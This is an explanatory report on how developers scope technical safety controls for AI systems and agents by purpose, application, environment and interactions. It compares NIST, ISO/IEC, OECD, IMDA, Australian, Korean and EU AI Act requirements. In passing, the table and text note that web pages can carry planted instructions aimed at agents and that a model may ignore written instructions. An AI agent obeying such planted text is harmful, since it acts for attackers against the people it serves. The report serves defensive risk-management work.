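# Scoping Technical Safety Controls for AI Systems by Purpose, Operating Environment and Interactions

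## What it means to fit safety controls to a system and its setting

A technical control is a safeguard that developers build into or around an artificial intelligence (AI) system to prevent or limit adverse impacts, meaning harm to people, society or the environment that the system causes or contributes to. Technical controls include access restrictions, content filters, monitors and shutdown mechanisms, but not staff policies or training courses.

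Before choosing safety controls, a developer has to establish what the system is for, who will use it, where it will run and which other systems it will interact with. This work is most conveniently called scoping. In the glossary to its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compared the main risk frameworks and found that "define", "identify", "map" and "scope" refer to roughly the same set of actions. All the frameworks treat these actions as a distinct step on which any risk assessment depends.

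### One model in two settings

Suppose a company builds two tools on the same language model, one that summarizes transcripts of internal meetings and another that works out what the company owes its suppliers and pays them. A mistake in a summary usually wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. The same kind of mistake in the payment tool sends money to the wrong account, and the bank may not get it back. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a very similar pair of examples. It offers guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions over several steps, usually by calling software tools.

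Both tools use the same model, so the developer cannot tell which controls to add by inspecting the model alone. For the summariser, it may be enough to limit which transcripts it can read and who receives the result. Moving money requires controls that would be excessive for meeting notes, as one of IMDA's case studies illustrates. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, runs its monthly payroll through an agent. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates and expense limits apply, and how large the total bank transfer may be. Salaries and account numbers stay inside a sealed hardware environment, and the agent sees only reference codes. The hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks whatever falls outside it and keeps a log.

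### The four scoping inputs

The four scoping inputs are facts about the system or its setting that determine which controls the system needs and how strict they must be.

*Intended purpose* is the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use the provider states. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The EU's AI Act has a nearly identical definition of intended purpose, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept to European product-safety law. *Intended application* is narrower and covers the particular task, sector and group of users for which people carry out that purpose. For example, a system whose purpose is summarising meetings might be applied to summarising case conferences for nurses on a hospital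 ward, which is riskier than most applications. *Operating environment* covers the physical, digital and organisational conditions in which the system runs. *Interactions* are its exchanges with other systems, such as databases, outside services and other agents.

Each input can change which hazards (potential sources of harm) exist, how likely harm is, how severe it would be, and which controls are feasible. The table gives an example of each. Most examples come from IMDA's lists of risk factors, and a few come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards.

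| Input | Hazards | Likelihood | Severity | Feasible controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only a system that pays can pay the wrong account | Complex tasks go wrong more often | Finance tolerates less error than note-taking | A routine task can follow a fixed procedure |
| Application | Customer records can leak | Some users, such as children, may not recognise a hazard | A wrong medical appointment can affect a patient's health | An employer can require training; a seller to households often cannot |
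| Environment | Web pages can carry planted instructions | The open web exposes an agent to more attacks than an internal knowledge base does | An isolated test space confines the damage | Cutting network access works only if the task can do without it |
| Interactions | Calls to outside services can leak data or overload those services | Several agents together behave less predictably than one | A wrong stock figure can trigger wrong orders further along | A vendor's agent may offer the buyer little visibility or control |

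The same fact about a system can affect both severity and likelihood. For example, IMDA lists access to external systems as a factor in severity, because it lets the agent leak data or disrupt those systems, and in likelihood, because it lets attackers reach the agent.

Feasibility, the last column, is easy to overlook. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has an explanatory recital on systems that could generate non-consensual intimate images. The recital lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters and abuse detection, and adds that they should be reasonable for the specific system. It also takes into account that a provider running its system through its own website can follow up cases of misuse, while one that has released its system as open source has far less control over it afterwards.

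### From description to residual risk

Once the inputs are known, the work follows a sequence that ISO/IEC set out for all kinds of products. The payment tool can serve as an example.

The developer first describes the system's likely users, the other people it may affect, its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a hurried clerk might approve every payment request without reading it.

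The next step is to identify the hazards and estimate the risk of each. ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. The definition gives no formula for combining probability and severity, and in practice the estimate is often rough. ISO (2025), a draft revision of the machinery-safety standard ISO 12100, acknowledges that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate and advises designers to put their resources into reducing risk instead of estimating it precisely. The draft also cautions against treating a clean accident record as proof of low risk, which is quite relevant to AI products that are only a few months old.

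If the risk is too high, the developer chooses controls in a fixed order of preference:

1. Remove the hazard, or shrink it, by design. The payment tool gets no function for changing a supplier's bank details.
2. Add protective measures against what remains, such as a block on transfers above a ceiling.
3. Inform users about the rest, for instance by telling clerks which invoice details the tool cannot check.

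The order is practical because, according to ISO/IEC, a measure built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas experience has shown that even good guards fail or get bypassed and that users may ignore instructions.

Written instructions to the model are a form of control with no obvious counterpart in traditional machines. They can look like part of the system's design, but the model may not follow them, just as a person may not follow a user manual. IMDA therefore recommends blocking a forbidden tool at the system level rather than telling the agent not to use it. But no fixed rule captures every form of harmful text, and there IMDA thinks safeguards that themselves rely on a model can be the most effective. Removing a hazard by design is also harder when the dangerous ability is the useful one. The EU recital on intimate images reflects this difficulty by leaving providers free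 to develop the general ability to generate images and relying mainly on safeguards around it.

Controls can create new problems. For example, reviewers who must approve every payment tire and come to trust the system too much. Under the draft of ISO 12100, designers check whether each new measure creates a new hazard and consider how strongly users will want to defeat a measure that slows their work.

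The next step is to verify that the controls work. For an agent, this can be as simple as attempting the forbidden actions and seeing whether the restrictions hold. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are applied. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that is accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society", so the decision requires judgement as well as test results.

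In another of IMDA's cases, the automation company Dayos followed much of this sequence for an agent that handles internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests by itself, such as password resets, subject to biweekly audits of a sample. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rates, so the case illustrates the method but does not show that the company gave the agent the right level of autonomy for each type of request.

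When any input changes, the developer goes through the sequence again. Stability Solutions, a data-infrastructure company, had 26 agents working internally with broad access to company information. When it built an agent to answer questions from outsiders, the users changed, and hostile questions became a hazard. The company gave the new agent a separate, curated set of data and had employees vet incoming messages before they reached the agent.

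### The limits of a machine

Engineers followed this sequence long before anyone applied it to AI. ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machinery safety, puts its clause on determining a machine's limits before its clause on identifying hazards (ISO, 2010). BSI's *BS EN ISO 14121-1:2007* (2007), the British edition of an earlier standard, uses the same order. The safety researchers Kjellén and Albrechtsen say the purpose of determining the limits is to get to know the machine and describe it well enough for the rest of the assessment. For example, an assessor needs to know whether a saw will be in a factory or a family garage to judge whether children will come near it.

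The current draft describes what the limits cover. *Use limits* include the intended use and foreseeable misuse, the operating modes, the users' training and physical abilities, and bystanders who may not know about the danger. *Space limits* cover the machine's range of movement, the room people need around it and its connection to the power supply. *Time limits* cover the expected life of the machine and its parts, and its service intervals. Other limits include temperature, weather and the material the machine will process. A band saw for meat and a band saw for wood may be much the same machine, but the designer has to assess the risks of each material separately. The draft also adds limits on the use of AI in a machine, such as the type of data used to train it.

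These limits closely match the four scoping inputs. Use limits correspond to purpose and application, while space limits and weather correspond to the operating environment. Interactions are less prominent in the list of limits, though the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the risks that arise when several machines work together as one. Time limits have no separate counterpart among the AI inputs, which is perhaps an omission, since models and the data around them also go out of date.

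The analogy is weaker in other respects. A robot arm's reach is physically limited by its length, but a limit that a software provider writes down has no effect until a control enforces it. The Machinery Regulation addresses this for machines whose behaviour evolves by requiring that their control systems not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". ISO 12100 also covers only injury and damage to health, a much narrower range of harm than AI can cause. The draft excludes illegal misuse from the assessment, apart from cyber threats that affect safety. Providers of AI systems can hardly do the same, because deliberate misuse is one of the main things their filters are meant to stop.

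### Law, standard and guidance

Developers find these demands in documents that differ greatly in how binding they are. A law binds everyone within its scope. Manufacturers may sell machinery in the EU only if it meets the essential safety requirements, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Those requirements include the sequence from limits to risk reduction. *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) already contained the same steps. The new regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the testing company Intertek (2025).

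A voluntary standard such as ISO 12100 is a technical text that companies may follow or ignore, unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, manufacturers that follow it are presumed to comply with the law it covers. A manufacturer can still comply another way, but then has to show compliance without that presumption. Guidance, such as IMDA's framework, is advice, and following it creates no such presumption.

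A standard can also arrive later than the law it is meant to support, or conflict with it. The Commission requested standards for the Machinery Regulation in January 2025, with adoption due a year later. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety software firm, reads the request as covering ISO 12100. Two drafts of the revised ISO 12100 then received negative votes, and IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026) reports that proposed wording on moving transmission parts conflicted with the regulation. A third draft, listed in BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), came out only in July 2026. Standards for the AI Act are also late. Duties for one main group of high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

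The sequence is fairly uncontroversial, but there are four views on which fact should come first. One starts from the declared purpose, because it determines whom the system can harm and the provider can be held accountable for what it declared. Another starts from the operating conditions, which engineers of automated vehicles specify as an operational design domain, because evidence of safety holds only for the conditions under which it was obtained. A third starts from the connections to other systems, because an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, whatever its purpose. The fourth starts from what the model can do, and sets capability thresholds that trigger stricter controls, because nobody can list in advance all the uses of a general-purpose model.

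## What the general AI risk frameworks ask developers to establish

The general AI risk frameworks all put scoping before the choice of controls, but they differ on how far scoping should determine those controls. The US government's rules for securing computer systems start from a ready-made set of controls and require reasons for changing it. Most of the other frameworks describe a process and let the developer choose the controls.

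### From context to response

The best-known framework is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2023). It is voluntary and meant for any sector and use. Its activities fall into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, *Map* establishes the context and the risks, *Measure* tests for those risks, and *Manage* decides what to do about them. When the OECD compared frameworks, it found that Map seemed the most specific and applicable to AI systems.

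Map has 18 short items, which NIST lists in a table matching them to clauses of an international standard. Under the broadest item, Map 1.1, the developer documents the system's intended purposes, the settings in which it will run, the types of users and their expectations, the relevant laws and norms, and the assumptions behind these. For a tool that pays suppliers, the developer might write that accounts clerks at one company will use it, and list the assumption that somebody has already checked each new supplier. Assumptions are easy to leave out, but this one points directly to a control that blocks payments to unchecked suppliers.

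Under Map 3.3, the developer specifies a "targeted application scope" based on the system's capability, context and category. This means deciding on the scope as well as describing it. If tests show that the payment tool misreads long contracts, the developer can remove some hazards by design by limiting the tool to simple invoices from suppliers already on file.

Under Map 4, the developer tracks the legal risks of third-party data and software (Map 4.1) and documents the internal controls for each component, including third-party AI (Map 4.2). A company that builds its payment tool on another company's model therefore needs to know which safeguards come with the model and which it has to add. Under Map 5.1, the developer estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. The evidence can include the expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback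 from outsiders.

Under Measure, developers use these facts in testing. They demonstrate the system's performance under conditions similar to those of deployment and document how far the results hold beyond the conditions in which they built the system. They also show that the residual risk stays within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond its knowledge limits.

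In Manage, the organisation first decides whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether to go ahead. This is hard to decide if nobody wrote the purpose down. The organisation then ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and chooses to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also considers non-AI alternatives and documents the residual risks for buyers and end users.

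These items don't specify which mitigation the developer should choose. One company might cap transfers at €1,000 while another requires a second person to approve each payment, and both would have followed the framework. NIST deliberately left this choice open because it wrote for organisations of every size and sector, but this means that following the framework is weak evidence that the chosen controls are strong enough.

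The framework also has little on interactions. NIST's introduction recognises that risks can arise from a system's interactions with other AI systems, but no item in Map calls for a list of the other systems an AI system will connect to. The closest items cover third-party components, which would leave out the bank's server. The server is not part of the payment tool, but most of the damage the tool can do passes through it.

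NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those changes affect which harms the framework mentions more than how developers scope a system, though the revision may well go further. NIST also writes *profiles*, which fit the framework to a technology or setting. It published one for generative AI in 2024, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for another on critical infrastructure.

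### Tailoring a ready-made set of controls

NIST takes a more prescriptive approach to computer security. Its SP 800-53 catalogues security and privacy controls, and a companion, SP 800-53B, sorts the security controls into three baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Federal agencies must use these baselines, and other organisations may.

An agency first rates how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, if somebody altered it, or if it became unavailable. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. The agency then *tailors* the baseline to the system:

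1. It identifies controls that the system inherits from elsewhere, such as the guards at the data centre.
2. It applies *scoping considerations*, which remove controls that have no bearing on the system. For example, rules for wireless access are irrelevant to a system without wireless connections. The considerations include the operating environment, the technology, the organisation's mission and the law.
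3. It selects compensating controls where the standard one is not feasible.
4. It fills in the blanks that many controls contain, such as the number of failed logins before an account locks.
5. It adds controls for threats that the baseline does not cover.

An agency using SP 800-53B documents its reasons for these decisions and may not drop a control for convenience. It has to justify leaving a control out, whereas a developer using the AI Risk Management Framework has to find a reason to add a safeguard. Having to justify omissions makes it harder to forget a control, but this approach depends on somebody having drawn up a sensible baseline, and the existing baselines were drawn up for ordinary information systems.

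NIST plans to fill that gap with *overlays*, sets of tailoring decisions that many organisations can share. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for particular risks, add guidance on applying them and set values that the catalogue leaves blank. For example, the least-privilege control limits a user or program to the access its task requires. An overlay for agents might explain whose access counts when an agent acts for an employee who can open far more files than the task needs.

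The five planned overlays cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and the security of AI developers themselves. These categories reflect the type of technology much more than the stakes. The predictive category, for instance, includes both recommendation services and software that reviews job applicants' résumés. Errors matter far more in résumé review than in film recommendation, because a bad score can keep someone from getting a job. An organisation that adopts the predictive overlay would therefore still have to adjust it to its own application.

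The work is behind schedule. NIST aimed to release the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay for discussion. In the outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place, so the overlay would add to ordinary security. The outline is still the latest document listed on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which was last updated on 20 October 2026. The new title follows a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The renaming did not change the five use cases.

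The overlays, even when finished, would cover only part of the problem because they address the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A résumé screener could satisfy every security control in the catalogue and still reject qualified applicants because of their age. Organisations can also adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### Certifying the process

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation handles AI. Auditors can certify a company against it, as they do for quality management or information security. The certificate applies to how the company manages AI, and a single certificate can cover dozens of AI systems.

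Clause 6.1.4 requires an impact assessment, in which the company considers how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 cover risk assessment and *risk treatment*. In risk treatment, the company decides how to respond to each risk and which controls it needs. It then compares those controls with a reference list in Annex A to check that it has not overlooked anything, and writes a statement of applicability, which gives its reasons for including or excluding controls.

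One entry in the annex, on intended use, has the company ensure that people use the system as its documentation describes. Most of the others also describe organisational work, such as assigning roles, documenting data or informing users. Event logging is among the few entries that resemble a technical control, and the company still decides what to log.

Leaving this choice to the organisation makes sense because the same standard has to serve a hospital, a bank and a two-person software firm, and no single list of filters and permissions would suit them all. Any such list would also go out of date quickly, and the organisation usually knows its own systems better than a standards committee can. However, two companies with identical payment tools can adopt very different controls and both be certified. The certificate is evidence that a seller has a method for choosing safeguards, but a buyer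 still has to ask about specific ones, such as a limit on transfers.

ISO/IEC 42001 also fits imperfectly with NIST's framework. NIST's table of matching clauses, based on the final draft of the standard, sensibly pairs Map 1.1 with the impact assessment. But it pairs Map 3.3, on the scope of the application, with clause 4.3 as well as with the items on impact assessment. Clause 4.3 is about the scope of the *management system*, such as which departments and activities it covers. A company could define that scope well without limiting what any of its products may do.

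Two companion documents give more detailed advice, and neither is meant for certification. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. According to the OECD's comparison of frameworks, ISO/IEC 23894's clauses run from "scope, context, criteria" (6.3) through risk assessment (6.4) to risk treatment (6.5), so scoping again comes first. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to assess the impacts of a single system. The assessor describes the system, its intended uses, its data and its operating environment, and uses that description to work out the actual and potential impacts (5.8). Of the three, ISO/IEC 42005 is probably the most useful for scoping, because it applies to individual systems.

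### Which facts matter, and how much

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* has the most explicit list of facts to gather. OECD committees approved it on 26 January 2026, and it was published in February. It is for three groups of multinational companies: those that supply inputs such as data, computing power or finance; those that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and those that only use them. The guidance is voluntary, but it is based on the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which governments have committed to promote. National contact points consider alleged violations of those guidelines.

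In Step 2.1, companies look for where risks may exist and where they may be most serious. The OECD gives seven kinds of information that can help a developer do this:

- how the system interacts with other AI systems
- the nature of the system, its use case or the product that contains it
- the type of user and the user's business objectives
- the sources of its data and software, any physical extension, and the human work involved
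- the geographic, social, economic and political context of deployment
- whether the system is competent at its task and has a sound scientific basis
- known or foreseeable circumstances of intended use and of misuse

The list covers all four scoping inputs and fills the gap that NIST's Map leaves on interactions. The OECD reasons that two systems may each be harmless alone but more capable of causing harm when they interact without guardrails. A sound scientific basis is also a useful addition. Suppose a company sells software that it claims can read honesty from faces. Careful access controls would do little for the people the software wrongly labels as liars, because the idea behind the product is faulty.

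Where it is impractical to assess every system in depth, the OECD suggests screening each new system with a short questionnaire and studying more closely any that show signs of high risk. Companies should repeat the scoping regularly and after significant changes, such as a move into a new country.

Developers next have to decide which risks to deal with first. Like ISO/IEC, the OECD combines likelihood with severity, but it breaks severity down into three factors. *Scale* is the gravity of the harm. *Scope* is its reach, for example the number of people affected. *Irremediability* is the extent to which the people or environment affected cannot be restored to their earlier situation.

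A harm can rate high on one factor and lower on another. The OECD's example of large scale is a system that determines the length of criminal sentences, where an error can do grave harm to a single person. Its example of large scope is a welfare system whose biased recommendations cancel financial aid for thousands of families. Its example of irremediability is a chatbot that advises a user to self-harm.

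These distinctions affect which controls a developer needs, though the OECD does not spell out the consequences in this form. If a company can reverse a mistake, such as a payment that the bank can recall within a day, it may be enough to detect and correct it quickly. If nobody can undo the harm, the developer needs controls that act beforehand, such as a filter on the chatbot's answers or a decision not to offer the chatbot to people in crisis. Wide scope is a reason to release a system gradually, so that an error reaches a few hundred families before it can reach thousands.

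The OECD has no formula for weighing the factors either. When one risk is severe but unlikely and another is mild but common, it expects the company to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. The company should also be able to show that its way of setting priorities is credible, and consulting the people affected can help. However, a company could use the lack of a formula to rank an inconvenient risk low.

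Step 3.1 covers prevention and mitigation. The OECD groups possible actions into four areas (data and training, transparency, security, and deployment) and says the appropriate ones depend on the system and use case. The technical tools it mentions include limits on the number of outputs a user can generate, content filters, detectors for AI-generated content, and fixed responses to certain inputs. It also recommends a way to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance departs from its intended use. The OECD offers all of these as examples and warns against treating them as a checklist.

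The effort should also be proportionate to the severity of the harm and to the company's involvement in it, size and resources. Adjusting for size and resources is awkward because a start-up and a large bank could release the same payment tool to the same customers, who would face the same danger from both. Allowing the start-up simpler paperwork seems fair, but its size is a weak reason to leave out the limit on transfers.

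OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that took part in the consultations, was disappointed with the final guidance. It mainly objects that the guidance does not set out the many harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. It also thinks the OECD should have named governments as users of AI and, in repressive states, as potential misusers. It wanted the guidance to state plainly that other standards and laws neglect remedies and the involvement of affected people. It still considers the guidance useful, partly because it covers steps that many parallel laws and standards miss.

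The first criticism matters for scoping because a developer with no list of harms can easily overlook the unfamiliar ones. The OECD in effect replies that it did not specify the risks so that the text would not go out of date. It did include a box of high-risk uses from other frameworks, such as hiring, border control and mental health advice to minors, but without explaining how each use harms people. The criticism about governments is only partly right. Step 2.1 lists law enforcement and intelligence agencies among the types of user to consider, and conflict zones among the contexts, but it gives no guidance for a developer that finds its customer is the security service of a repressive state.

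### Required criteria in Australia and South Korea

The AI technical standard for government agencies from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is far more detailed. It has 148 criteria, 90 required and 58 recommended, covering a system from design to decommissioning. Criterion 27 requires an agency to define the problem, its context, the intended use and the people affected. It must then assess alternatives, including ones without AI (criterion 28), analyse possible harms (38) and build in mechanisms for prevention, detection and intervention (39).

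After the design stage, the agency must select data and algorithms that suit the stated purpose, and must test the system with a range of users in their real operating contexts. However, all three criteria on integration are only recommended, including the one on finding suitable tests for integration with the operational environment, other systems and data (111). An agency could therefore meet every required criterion without a dedicated test of how, for example, a new assistant behaves once it is connected to a payroll database.

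The standard does require agencies to watermark generated media, tell users when they are dealing with an AI system and release systems in phases. It only recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the system's security and privacy protections. This is surprising for systems that may hold citizens' records.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, legally binds private companies. Its requirements have two separate triggers, the system's area of use and the amount of computation used to train it. Under Article 33, a company checks in advance whether its system is "high-impact", a category defined by a list of areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan decisions. If it is, Article 34 requires measures that include a risk-management plan, human oversight and user protection, and Article 35 encourages an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.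 If the training computation exceeds a threshold set by decree, Article 32 requires the company to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, whatever its purpose.

The second trigger uses computation as a rough sign of capability. It covers powerful systems with no declared high-impact use, but not a small model that makes bad loan decisions, which the first trigger is meant to cover. Apart from the duty in Article 31 to notify users and label AI-generated output, the act mostly specifies kinds of measures and leaves the technical details to companies and later guidance.

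### How the documents compare

Several other documents each concentrate on one scoping input. The EU's AI Act and prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management that supports it, start from the system's declared purpose. ISO 34503 gives makers of automated vehicles a way to specify operating conditions. IMDA's framework for agents emphasizes tools and permissions. NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* addresses what a powerful model could help a malicious user do.

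| Document | Scoping inputs it names | Does it prescribe particular controls? | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | Purpose, application, setting; third-party components, but no list of connections | No | Voluntary; under revision |
| SP 800-53B | Mission, environment, technology | Yes, a baseline to tailor | Mandatory for US federal agencies |
| NIST, AI control overlays | Type of AI system, single or multiple agents | Yes, security controls | Voluntary; no full draft yet |
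| ISO/IEC 42001 | Intended use, foreseeable misuse, context | No; reference list to check against | Voluntary; certifiable |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Intended uses, deployment environment | No | Voluntary guidance |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Scope and context in general | No | Voluntary guidance |
| OECD, due diligence guidance | All four | No; gives examples | Voluntary; contact points consider complaints |
| Digital Transformation Agency, AI technical standard | Purpose, users, context; integration recommended | Some, such as watermarks | Required and recommended criteria for government agencies |
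| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Area of use; training computation | A few, such as labelling | Law |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse | Some, such as logging for high-risk systems | Law |
| prEN 18228 | Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse | No; sets a process | Draft standard |
| ISO 34503 | Operating conditions of automated vehicles | No | Voluntary standard |
| IMDA, agent framework | All four, especially tools and access | Recommends some | Guidance |
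| NIST, draft on misuse of foundation models | Model capability and likely misuse | No; recommends practices | Voluntary; draft |

The last column understates the pressure on some companies. According to the OECD, business customers increasingly consider AI risk management when they choose suppliers, so a voluntary standard can become a condition of sale. Regulators can also ask the same questions during inspections. OCC (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. Its first component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use", which a bank would have trouble showing if it had never written down what its payment agent was for. The second is a classification of the system's risk.

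## Starting from the declared purpose

Bank examiners ask for a defined purpose first, and European product law has required much the same for decades. The maker of a lift or a pacemaker states what the product is for, assesses its dangers in that use and is responsible for them. The EU's AI Act extends this approach to AI systems.

A stated purpose is useful mainly because it makes the list of risks finite. A language model can write poems, explain a rash or rank job applicants, and nobody could list every harm that might follow. A company that sells the model as a tool for marking school essays has to think about unfair marks, unusual dialects and pupils who learn which phrases score well, but it can leave out wrong medical advice.

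A purpose also gives testers something to measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that accuracy in the AI Act means how well a system performs its intended task, and that the Act sets no metric or threshold for it. An error rate of 5 per cent might be fine for a system that suggests which essays a teacher should reread, but far too high for one that decides which students pass.

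A declared purpose also makes responsibility easier to assign. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), the provider defines the purpose in the instructions for use, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system under its own authority) must keep to it. The provider is responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses but not for arbitrary ones. If a school used the essay marker to decide which pupils to expel, the school would be responsible for that choice.

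These advantages depend on the company stating the purpose honestly. A company could describe a narrow purpose in the manual and advertise a much broader one. Article 3(12) of the Act addresses this by defining a system's intended purpose by its promotional and sales materials as well as its instructions and technical documentation. A company whose advertisements promise fair grades in every subject would struggle to claim later that it intended the system only for history essays.

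### From purpose to controls in the AI Act

Most of the Act's technical duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a product that falls under the laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring and CV sorting as examples of high-risk uses.

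*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, also ties the definition of a product's safety component more closely to the provider's intention. A component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software solely for convenience or efficiency does not qualify, but the definition still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Software that predicts which floors of a building will be busy is therefore a convenience feature of a lift, unless its failure could make the lift move with its doors open.

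The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which under Article 3(13) can result from interaction with other AI systems. For example, a school might transcribe essays for the essay marker with a handwriting reader that garbles words, so that pupils with poor handwriting lose marks.

Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in a way that takes into account their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An essay-marking system and a surgical robot fall under the same articles but need quite different controls.

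Article 9 sets out the risk-management process. In the European Commission's *Article 9*, which has the text as of July 2026, the provider repeats four steps throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
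3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring the system after its release.
4. Adopt targeted measures against the risks.

The provider only has to deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, the provider of a system that marks essays does not have to deal with the problem of parents paying for tutors.

The measures follow the same order as in machinery safety, with training for deployers where appropriate. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, maintains that Article 9 sets no priorities among these measures. The article does not rank them explicitly, but it reserves added controls for risks the provider cannot eliminate, so the order seems fairly clear.

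The wording on misuse is more awkward, because the step on adopting measures refers back only to the risks of intended use. Read alone, that step would let a provider evaluate a likely misuse and then do nothing about it. But paragraph 5 calls for design measures against all the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated. The measures should probably cover misuse too, since evaluating it would otherwise have little point.

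Before release, the provider must set metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. Setting them first stops the provider from deciding what counts as a pass after seeing the results. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm vulnerable groups or people under 18. This matters for an essay marker because nearly everyone it grades will be under 18.

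Under Article 13, the instructions for use give the deployer the system's purpose, the level of accuracy established in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create risks.

Under Article 15, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The provider can use backups or fail-safe plans for this. For example, if the school's handwriting reader fails, the essay marker could hold the essays for a teacher instead of marking blank pages. Article 15 also requires protection against attacks, such as inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

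Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe how the system interacts, or could interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. This is closer to an inventory of connections than anything in NIST's Map function. Recital 65 adds that risk management should cover risks from the interaction between a system and its environment. However, the provider writes the description before it knows what each customer will connect to the system, and Annex IV does not require it to limit the connections it describes.

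### When the duties begin

The Act does not yet require companies to do any of this. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's amending regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

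A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore release an essay-marking system for private schools in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the requirements, although few AI products go that long without a significant change.

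For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The draft standard for risk management

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent to their members for comment in May 2026. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the clauses on identifying risks start with the intended purpose (6.2.1), followed by reasonably foreseeable misuse (6.2.2), the system characteristics that bear on risk (6.2.3), and finally the hazards and the situations that expose people to them (6.2.4). For agents, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the relevant characteristics include the level of autonomy, meaning which actions need a person's involvement and which the agent carries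 out by itself.

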